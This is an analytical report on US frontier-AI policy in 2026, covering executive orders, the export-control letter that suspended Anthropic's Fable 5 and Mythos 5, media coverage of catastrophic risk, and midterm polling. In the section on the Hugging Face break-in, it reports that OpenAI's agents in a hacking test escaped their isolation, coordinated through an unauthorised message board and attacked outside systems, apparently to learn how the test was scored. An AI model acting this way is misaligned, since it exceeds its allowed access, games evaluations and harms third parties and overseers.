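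Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described it as broadly continuing the federal practice of voluntary tests and partnerships, and noted that some of its tasks resembled those in Biden's order. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the order was a large change from what Trump had said in 2025 but a small one from what the institute had been doing since 2024. The Congressional Research Service also noted that developers could decline to take part and that the order provided no new funding.

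The table compares the main documents, together with the letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic ten days after Order 14409.

| Document | Who takes part | Dangers named | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, October 2023 | Every developer above a size threshold, by law | Biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on events, self-copying | None |
| CAISI's mandate, June 2025 | Developers that sign an agreement | Cyber, biological and chemical | None |
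| Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers that choose to | Cyber | None, but up to 30 days of early access |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | One company, by law | None in detail, according to Anthropic | Licence needed before any foreign national could use the models |

### The controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 more than seven weeks before the voluntary testing scheme was due, so the company could not yet join it. Anthropic switched off both models because of export controls imposed in a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

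The document was an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence for an export that the general rules may not restrict. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick signed the letter and that it covered any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to apply export controls both to AI models and to access to them. Biden's withdrawn rule would have covered model weights, while the letter also covered people who only used a model through Anthropic's service. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so lawyers had to rely on Anthropic's description.

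The trigger was the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic (2026) named other models that could produce the same demonstration, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers saw less wrong with the original product than the letter implied. But this account came from Anthropic, soon after the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments.

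The government relaxed the controls in steps, first approving Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). It ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). In return, Anthropic added a filter that flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government testers wider access before release (Constellation Research, *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). It is unclear how much this added, since the company was already giving CAISI unreleased models.

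Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce", partly because of an earlier dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk over the company's limits on military use, and Anthropic's lawsuit was still ongoing in June. The label can keep a supplier's products out of defence work, and the law behind it was written to address sabotage by foreign adversaries.

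Officials treated the company inconsistently in these months. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum asking officials to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to national security staff, and a week later the Commerce Department cut off two of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had argued that the problem was not specific to Mythos, because other companies' models would soon have the same cyber abilities.

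### Does a licence exist in practice?

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who joined OpenAI in 2026, wrote about the episode in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. He concluded that, whatever the written policy, every frontier company now needs "an explicit green light from the government" before it releases a leading model.

Ball concedes that Anthropic was formally free to go ahead. The week-old order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and Sacks had praised OpenAI for widely releasing GPT-5.5, which he said was about as capable as Mythos. Ball still thinks Anthropic was naive. It was fighting the Pentagon, disagreed with the administration about export controls and state laws, and supported Democratic candidates. He writes that a company in that position should have been extremely cautious, because the law no longer settles whether it can go ahead.

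Ball compares this informal permission with the approval of new medicines. When the Food and Drug Administration rejects a drug, it must rely on reasons that Congress listed and explain itself in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Anthropic had only a negotiation and a letter without detailed reasons. Ball wants a statute that limits officials as well as companies, but he does not want a drug-style regulator for AI.

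Following the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, he would let voters and legislators decide how much catastrophic risk the country accepts, and leave the technical question of how serious a particular bypass is to competing private bodies under public supervision. Such a law would stop officials from improvising, but it would leave many important judgements with specialists, so it might make the subsystem more predictable without making it more open.

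The practice may have extended beyond Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That was a request, though, and OpenAI may have agreed because it wanted goodwill, because the terms suited it, or because it had seen what happened to a competitor. Ball is right in the narrow sense that the June letter required a licence for two models for 18 days.

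One reader who replied to the essay asked what Anthropic should have done differently. It had already restricted the first Mythos model to selected partners and briefed the National Security Agency and the Pentagon. Even if it had waited for an official test and passed, the reader argued, officials could have acted as soon as somebody found a partial bypass. If that is right, "licence" is too strong a word, because a company can rely on a licence. Another reader thought a broken relationship was the cause, rather than any change in the assessed risk. In that case, the rules could change whenever relationships do.

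The case also involves only one company, which had unusually bad relations with the White House. It can't show how officials would treat Google or Meta if someone found a similar bypass in their models.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the Federal Trade Commission

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, the same day as the White House Accord. It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains CAISI's third name. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order places no duties on companies. The order does give the president's science adviser until late November to draft a legal definition of the new term, but does not say whether the public will see the draft. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could change which companies and products existing laws cover.

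The four-member Super Intelligence Force first met in the last week of October. Baker Botts describes its task as deciding whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. That work requires no new statute, and all the members are administration officials.

One of its vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also leads the Federal Trade Commission, which opened its inquiry into several AI companies after AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other systems. The commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. That ban could give legal force to voluntary promises, since a company that publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it may be deceiving its customers. Arnold & Porter warns the Accord's signatories of this risk and adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act against a listed company for misleading investors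 with such promises.

Ferguson has also cautioned against letting companies use safety fears to win rules that protect them from competitors. His investigation of the leading companies and distrust of their proposals make it hard to see him as part of a friendly closed group. But the inquiry was still at an early stage at the end of October, and the only firm dates set by early December were for the Accord's voluntary controls.

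### What lasted and what did not

| Feature | Late 2024 | Late 2026 | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that dealt with the White House | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others | The same, with xAI added | Yes |
| Early access to models | Agreements with two companies | Agreements with at least five | Yes, and it grew |
| Testing institute | US AI Safety Institute | The same body under a third name, with fewer staff | Partly |
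| Lead agency for testing | Commerce | Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, with Commerce consulted | No |
| Legal duty to report large training runs | In Order 14110, with a permanent rule proposed | None at federal level | No |
| Public access to the rules | Published proposal, open to comments | Unpublished testing framework | No |
| The 10^26 threshold | Federal order | State bills and the proposed FRONTIER Act | Yes, outside the orders |

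The reversals support the view that the president governs this field. Trump cancelled a legal duty on his first day and later reshaped a draft order because of his own worries about China. His Commerce Secretary then shut down Anthropic's newest products with a letter. Policy also swung within one presidency, from the withdrawal of export controls on model weights in 2025 to the letter to Anthropic in 2026. No member of the supposed closed circle was able to protect Anthropic. The AI companies have no defender in Congress comparable to the nuclear industry's joint committee.

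The parts that lasted support the view that a closed subsystem survived each change. The Biden and Trump orders both relied on companies for information, and neither gave officials the power to block a release. More than a year after the election, the institute was still testing the same companies' models under a new name, as Cairney's account of stable groups would predict. Even Anthropic soon returned, signing the Accord three months after the controls ended, alongside the president whose administration had imposed them. Cairney's account fits only partly, because the organisations stayed but most of the officials left.

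These two views conflict less than they seem to, because presidential power has not made the field more open. When Trump ended the reporting rule, he also ended a process in which anyone could comment. Officials and companies then wrote the testing framework and settled the June dispute in private. Order 14409 brings in banks, hospitals and utilities, which may receive covered models early. But the companies and the government choose them, and the order gives them no part in deciding how to test a model or when to release it.

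## News coverage of catastrophic AI risk since 2023

Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled their June 2026 dispute in private, but reporters followed it closely. News coverage can help open a closed subsystem, as it did in American crime policy in the late 1960s. But coverage can also fade before anything changes, and reporters may get most of their information from the people they cover.

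### Why attention fades, and what it leaves behind

The best-known account of fading attention comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, asked how long Americans would stay interested in pollution, and answered with a sequence of five stages that he called the issue-attention cycle:

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
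2. In the stage of alarmed discovery, dramatic events make the public anxious, and politicians promise that they can solve the problem quickly.
3. People then learn that a solution would cost a great deal, and that the arrangements causing the problem also benefit many of them.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue arrives.
5. In the post-problem stage, attention stays low, with occasional revivals.

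Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and he lists three features of those problems in an extract reproduced in Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). Only a minority suffers directly, the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the subject isn't exciting enough to hold an audience once the dramatic events stop. Catastrophic AI risk fits this list only partly. Hardly anyone has suffered from it yet, and powerful companies profit from the technology, but machines escaping human control are a more exciting subject than poor public transport, one of Downs's examples. The risk may therefore return to the news more easily than most problems.

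Downs also noticed that agencies created at the height of concern usually outlast that concern. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still ran anti-poverty programmes after poverty had left the headlines. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that such agencies can also change who governs an issue. When attention recedes and specialists take over again, they work under new rules and sometimes alongside new members. But a burst of attention can also create a policy monopoly, as enthusiasm for atomic energy did in the 1950s.

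Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea of that cycle on 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which an American federal organisation was created, abolished or replaced by another dealing with a similar problem. In five policy areas, organisational activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. The figure is rough, since their table puts the peak for education, one of the five, in the 1970s, too late for such a comparison. But it supports the view that government seldom goes back to ignoring a subject. The peaks in organisational change came during a peak in public concern or just after it.

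### What researchers have counted

Nobody seems to have published a count of news about catastrophic AI risk alone. The clearest yearly figures come from a finance paper, Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which covers 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. The share of articles containing at least one of 33 terms for AI and one of 139 words for risk or uncertainty rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a sharp increase after 2022.

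Much of that increase may reflect how often a business newspaper now mentions AI. An article about an AI company's shares that also mentions a risk of recession would count. Shen reduced the problem by sorting the articles into 18 topics, reading 20 from each, and dropping four topics in which fewer than five of the 20 discussed harm from AI. She then matched the remaining topics to seven categories of risk. The category closest to catastrophe, failures of AI systems themselves, received no weight in any topic. The *Journal* did publish such stories, including one about a "godfather of AI" who feared human extinction, but they did not shape any of the main topics.

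Shen's results also suggest that news coverage often follows government action. One of her series is labelled misinformation, but its peaks came mostly from coverage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders, state legislation and the companies' voluntary pledges. So a peak in AI-risk news is sometimes a response to what officials did rather than outside pressure on them.

Other studies look at tone. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz examined thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and found that concern about losing control of AI was already growing, alongside hope for uses such as healthcare. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted sentences by the kind of situation their words describe, and found a much larger share of warnings after ChatGPT appeared. References to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no further explanation also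 became more common, which gives an advantage to people who can tell reporters what the dangers are.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to infer the moral of each of 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They found that North American stories leaned towards caution. The American press varies, though, and much of it writes for investors and managers. Nearly two-thirds of the 12,385 articles on AI's harms collected for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) came from American outlets, and the three largest American sources were Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider. *The Guardian* supplied 38 per cent of the British articles.

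The most recent figures come from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for companies. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports CARMA's analysis of 6,006 articles from 45 countries and territories in the first half of 2026. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), written for a public relations trade site, summarises CARMA's next report, which covers 3,481 articles from July to September.

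| Share of articles | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about AI | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| Balanced | Not given | 12% | 32% |
| Negative or neutral (the remainder) | Not given | 41% | 36% |
| Presenting AI as a risk or harm | 28% | Not given | 41% |

Positive articles became much less common over the summer, and balanced ones mostly replaced them. The share of all other articles, which includes all the hostile coverage, shrank slightly. CARMA counts AI stories of every kind worldwide, so its figures are much weaker evidence about coverage of catastrophic risk than about AI coverage in general.

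### Extinction becomes news in 2023

On 22 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

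Many people who followed AI at the time remember these weeks as the first peak in coverage of catastrophic risk. They are probably right, but their view rests on impressions. The effects of the coverage are also hard to tell, because governments were already acting. Britain announced its AI taskforce in April, between the letter and the statement, and the White House called in four companies' chief executives on 4 May. Press attention and official action seem to have reinforced each other, as with crime in the 1960s.

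News coverage then followed government events. President Biden signed his AI order on 30 October, and on 1 and 2 November Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The American and British governments announced their testing institutes that week. Both institutes still existed at the end of 2026, as both Downs, and Baumgartner and colleagues, would expect, but they had different names and the American one did different work. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, the American institute's history falls somewhere between maintenance and succession.

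Two weeks after Bletchley, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many reports presented the affair as a fight between safety and commerce, but a law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The crisis dominated technology news for a week but produced no law or public body. It left OpenAI's board with fewer sceptics, because Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against Altman, departed.

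### The race with China

The policy image changed over the next year and a half. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at much lower cost, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The organisers had already dropped the word "safety" from the event's title.

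This looks like Downs's third stage, in which people realize how much they would have to give up to solve the problem. Slowing AI development now appeared to mean losing to China as well as forgoing growth. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in the same period. But the *Journal*'s count was still rising in 2025, so attention to AI's risks in general did not decline. Downs's cycle can describe at most the rise and fall of one way of talking about those risks.

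It is also uncertain how far the press followed Washington. According to Sanchis, loss of human oversight was the dominant worry in 2025 coverage of AI risk. An "AI arms race" between the United States and China was among the four leading narratives in her data for the first half of 2026, when war between the United States and Iran also drew attention to military AI. By then, reports of risk had shifted towards cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and weapons. Officials may therefore have described AI development as a race before reporters did, but her sample is global, which makes it a poor test of what American newspapers printed.

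### From Mythos to Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was skilled at cyberattacks, brought a frightening capability back into the news. There is no separate count of stories about it. Sanchis found a dramatic rise in coverage of Anthropic and its chief executive in the first half of the year, but attributes it to the company's clashes with the government over military use and export controls. Mythos did lead to an official response, Order 14409, but officials also had access to classified briefings, so the news coverage may have had little to do with it.

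The next burst of coverage followed an attack by AI agents belonging to OpenAI, which broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. (An agent is a program that can carry out many steps without further instructions.) Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to Doglu, coverage grew from a cybersecurity story into a wider one about systems beyond human control.

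In September, fear and concern led excitement for the first time in CARMA's sample, making up 38 per cent of emotional signals against 32 per cent. The break-in probably contributed, but that month Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for slower development, and more than a thousand employees had signed a statement in July. A mid-September review of the world press in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, found commentators accepting that the danger was real, though some suspected business leaders of stirring up fear for their own benefit. The hacking changed the mind of a writer in *Der Spiegel*, who admitted that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as publicity.

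| Burst | Evidence of a peak in coverage | What remained by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and statement, March–May 2023 | Impression | Voluntary pledges; the British taskforce, now UK AISI |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Impression | Two testing institutes, both renamed |
| OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023 | Impression | A different company board; no law or public body |
| Mythos, spring 2026 | Impression; coverage of Anthropic rose partly for other reasons | A voluntary testing scheme with unpublished rules |
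| Hugging Face and the warnings, July–September 2026 | CARMA's figures on tone | A voluntary accord, a presidential task force and a pending investigation |

The last row is the hardest to fill because several things were already under way. For example, the FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI's admission, but its sponsors had already published their June draft. The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force came soon after the wave of fear, and neither existed in any form before it. Both consist of people the president chose or companies he invited, so even if they last, they are not open.

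### Attention that stays inside the group

Publicity threatened the nuclear monopoly because it came with a rival description of the problem and a court willing to act on it, and both were needed. Baumgartner and Jones (2000), in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, point out that where rules settle who has standing to take part, established members can dismiss people who want radical change as uninformed, irresponsible or dangerous. News coverage does not change those rules. If a frightened legislator responds by asking a testing institute to investigate, and the institute asks the company for the model, the same people still handle the problem, though more people are watching.

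The rival image of nuclear power also included distrust of the people in charge, whereas the 2023 warnings about AI were mainly about the danger. Because executives had signed the extinction statement, they could appear to be candid experts who understood the problem best, and if only experts understand a danger, there is a reason to leave it to them. The Hugging Face attack was less comfortable for the companies because the victim announced it before the developer did, and an outside investigator described what had happened inside a supposedly secure test.

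Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in CARMA's sample for the first half of 2026, and their comments were the most positive. An earlier CARMA report, described by Marketing-Interactive, found that chief executives made up 43 per cent of those who spoke up for AI's benefits, academics 26 per cent and regulators 20 per cent. Worried comments came mainly from creators. The two reports measure different things, so they don't show that executives became more prominent.

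Reporters depend on the companies for information much as officials do, and a company has someone ready to explain a new model on the day of its release. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute said that reporters tended to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto of the University of North Carolina said that newsrooms did not follow up, because they had moved on by the time anyone could find out whether a product had worked. If this is right, companies influence when the public pays attention as well as what it hears. Their control is limited, however, because reporters can open a critical article with a company's quotation as easily as a flattering one, and chief executives were among the least trusted sources on AI in Sanchis's survey data.

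The executives' share may also be lower in stories about catastrophe, where academics such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are prominent, but nobody has measured it. A useful count would include only articles about extinction or loss of control, record each person quoted and their employer, and note whether outsiders were asked to define the problem or only to react to a company's version of it.

Critics who reject the companies' account of the danger appeared in the news in the autumn of 2026. *Press*, the AI Now Institute's list of its own media appearances, includes a *WIRED* article of 10 November for which ten experts described what they considered the real dangers. One of them, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called the extinction claims unsubstantiated and recommended established risk-assessment methods. The list also includes a Coda Story report, "Who will get to define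 the danger?", on a crowded People's AI Assembly in late October, where the audience cheered the former antitrust chief Lina Khan and laughed at the jokes of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani.

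## Public opinion and the 2026 midterm elections

By the autumn of 2026, American public opinion on AI was about as uneasy as the press coverage. In an October poll for ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Such a majority doesn't automatically threaten a closed group, because legislators can safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold but few vote on. This is one reason specialists settle so many issues.

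### Concern, support for rules, and salience

Polls about AI measure concern, support for regulation and salience, which are easy to confuse. Concern is how people feel about the technology and what harm they expect from it. Support for regulation is whether they would back a particular rule. Salience is how much weight they give the issue when they vote or rank problems, and it can change while opinion does not. For example, Butler's *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living* reports that in Marquette University Law School's national polls, the share of Americans who called the Iran war their top concern fell from 24 per cent in April 2026 to 10 per cent in July, although their view of the war had not improved.

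Most of the rise in general concern about AI had happened by late 2023. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, then stayed near 50 per cent until at least mid-2025. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024. Both pollsters also offered a middle answer, and in 2024 more than half of Gallup's respondents said AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

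The newer worries are more specific. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27 per cent of workers fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The share was 22 per cent in 2023, so all of the increase since then came in the latest year. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which concern about AI's environmental effects also grew over the year.

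Support for strict rules looks high. CNBC's October poll found that 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress adopted safety rules, while 32 per cent wanted them to continue to avoid falling behind China (UA.News, *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*). In a study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Both questions concern frontier models, and in both cases voters favoured far stricter rules than any now in force.

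However, few people have thought much about such rules before a pollster calls, so a sponsor can get very different answers by changing how it describes the rules. Two 2024 polls on California's SB 1047 show how large the effect can be. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. Fifty-nine per cent supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told them that it would create a new state agency and could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying bureaucrats. Only 28 per cent supported it.

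The sponsor can also choose which voters to ask and which results to announce. Climate Power, a campaign group, said after the 2026 election that an exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). A mid-October CNBC poll, which Hart worked on with a Republican firm, found a national gap of 8 points: 32 per cent of voters trusted Democrats more on data-centre expansion, 24 per cent trusted Republicans more and 27 per cent chose neither party. Battleground voters may differ from the rest of the country, so question wording may not explain the whole difference.

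### How much voters cared

The table shows that the apparent salience of AI depends on the question asked. *The New York Times* figure comes from the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), and NBC's October figure from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Pew's figure comes from Pew Research Center (2026), Navigator's from Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), and AP-NORC's from National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. The exit-poll figure comes from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

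| What pollsters asked about | Poll, 2026 | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The most important issue in deciding a vote for Congress | *New York Times*/Siena, October | Under 1% |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC, October | 3% |
| The one issue candidates should discuss, in the voter's own words | Pew, July | Under 4% |
| Policy priorities | Navigator, September | 16% |
| Whether new AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | AP-NORC, October | About 40% |
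| Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote | Exit poll, 3 November | 56% |

Voters who can name only one issue have to leave out the economy to choose AI. If exit pollsters ask whether AI was a major factor, voters can say yes and also say yes to prices, corruption and anything else on the list. The question also reminds people of an issue they might not have mentioned themselves. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten voters wanted Congress to give high priority to living costs and seven in ten to ending the Iran war, so 40 per cent for AI laws was fairly low.

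For this reason, AI's rank is more informative than the 56 per cent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. AI came tenth of eleven in Gallup's pre-election list, ahead of only climate change. The top issues were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

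CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes AI data centres as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. This may not be independent confirmation, because American networks have usually paid jointly for one exit poll. CNN's exit-poll question about the top issue does not test this finding either, because voters apparently could not choose AI. The answers listed in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), from the economy at 39 per cent to crime at 3 per cent, add up to 100 without it.

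Single-choice questions can also understate how much voters care about AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that voters mainly fear data centres will raise their electricity bills, and such a voter may well answer "cost of living". Someone worried about losing a job to AI may answer "the economy". This applies much less to catastrophic risk, since a voter who fears that AI will escape human control has no obvious reason to answer "cost of living".

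AI did become more salient during the year. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues but found it had risen more than any other over the previous year. Navigator's 16 per cent was more than double its December figure. Congressional staff may not have noticed at first. In April, only 6 per cent of the senior staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93 per cent for inflation.

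For comparison, 46 per cent of Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). NBC's 3 per cent figure, which covered data centres as well as AI, came three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The data-centre backlash

The largest data centres train and run AI models. Residents near proposed sites complain about electricity bills, water use, noise, land use and tax breaks for the operators. In Gallup's May poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48 per cent of Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). CNBC's October poll found 63 per cent of voters against one within ten miles of their home and 13 per cent in favour. Even supporters of Trump's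 MAGA movement opposed one by 40 per cent to 29. In NPR's *A new poll shows what voters are thinking* (2026), 58 per cent of voters expected data-centre construction to have a negative effect on the country.

The industry responds that data centres create jobs and tax revenue and that operators intend to pay for the energy they use. Earlier in the year, more people told CBS that data centres would be good for local tax revenue than said they would be bad for it, but this has not made many of them want one nearby.

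Opponents also won all but two of the 41 local measures on data centres that Reason counted in the 3 November votes. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, perhaps a different figure because the outlet counted later or included different measures. Cato adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements.

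Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns. So did several Democrats who ran for the House, including Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and Paige Cognetti in Pennsylvania, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. But Democrats who led with data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis in a social media post cited by Reason. Reason attributes this to candidates in both parties having turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to distinguish themselves with. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the subject. The comparison doesn't support the idea that opposing data centres won many seats by itself.

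### The national swing

A simpler explanation for the results is that voters were unhappy with President Trump and the economy. In CNN's exit poll, 38 per cent of voters approved of him. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, about four in ten voters said they had voted for Congress to express opposition to him, and just under two in ten to support him (Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)). The split was already similar in July, when 42 per cent of registered voters saw their vote as one against Trump and 22 per cent as one for him, according to the Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026).

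If 3 per cent of voters cared most about AI and would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, a candidate who won all of them would gain three points on the opponent, enough to decide a close race. But Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and a Democrat won the Senate race there in 2026. AI can't account for most of a change that large, even if the attacks on "Data Center Darline" helped.

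CBS found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but this doesn't establish that the issue moved votes. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. Voters who already disliked the president may also have disliked an industry that he promoted. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the Democrats' voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most.

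### What the backlash does to rules for frontier models

The most direct poll evidence on catastrophic risk is the ABC survey, which asked Americans whether the growth of AI carried a high risk of various harms.

| Harm | Share seeing a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
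| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the population sees a high risk of extinction, including 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans. That is a large share, but they were responding to a prompt, and probably not all of them would rank extinction among their main reasons for voting. Hacking came first in the table, and officials already test frontier models for it, so it could link the public's worries to the specialists' work more easily than extinction could.

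The election's concrete results had little to do with either danger. A city that bans a data centre gains no control over how anyone tests a model or who may stop its release. The company can build somewhere else, and Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Enough local bans could make training more expensive, which would slow the companies but not give outsiders a say in their safety decisions.

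The early fights over nuclear reactors were also local before they grew into a national challenge to the experts. But those fights were about the safety of the reactor itself, while a resident who objects to higher electricity bills may be satisfied if the company pays for its own power. Trump has said that developers should compensate communities and supply their own electricity. If they do, the backlash could shrink without anyone changing the rules for frontier AI.

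The campaign did more damage to the favourable image of AI as a race with China. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Politico that "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to. CNBC's question included that argument for continuing, and only a third of voters accepted it. A policy monopoly needs an image that most people accept, and AI companies and the White House don't have one, though they benefit from most voters thinking about other issues.

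### What the winners say they will do

Several Democrats have promised to use their new majorities to act on AI. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the House to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democratic Commission on AI, has promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, has put more weight on preserving innovation. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has already introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

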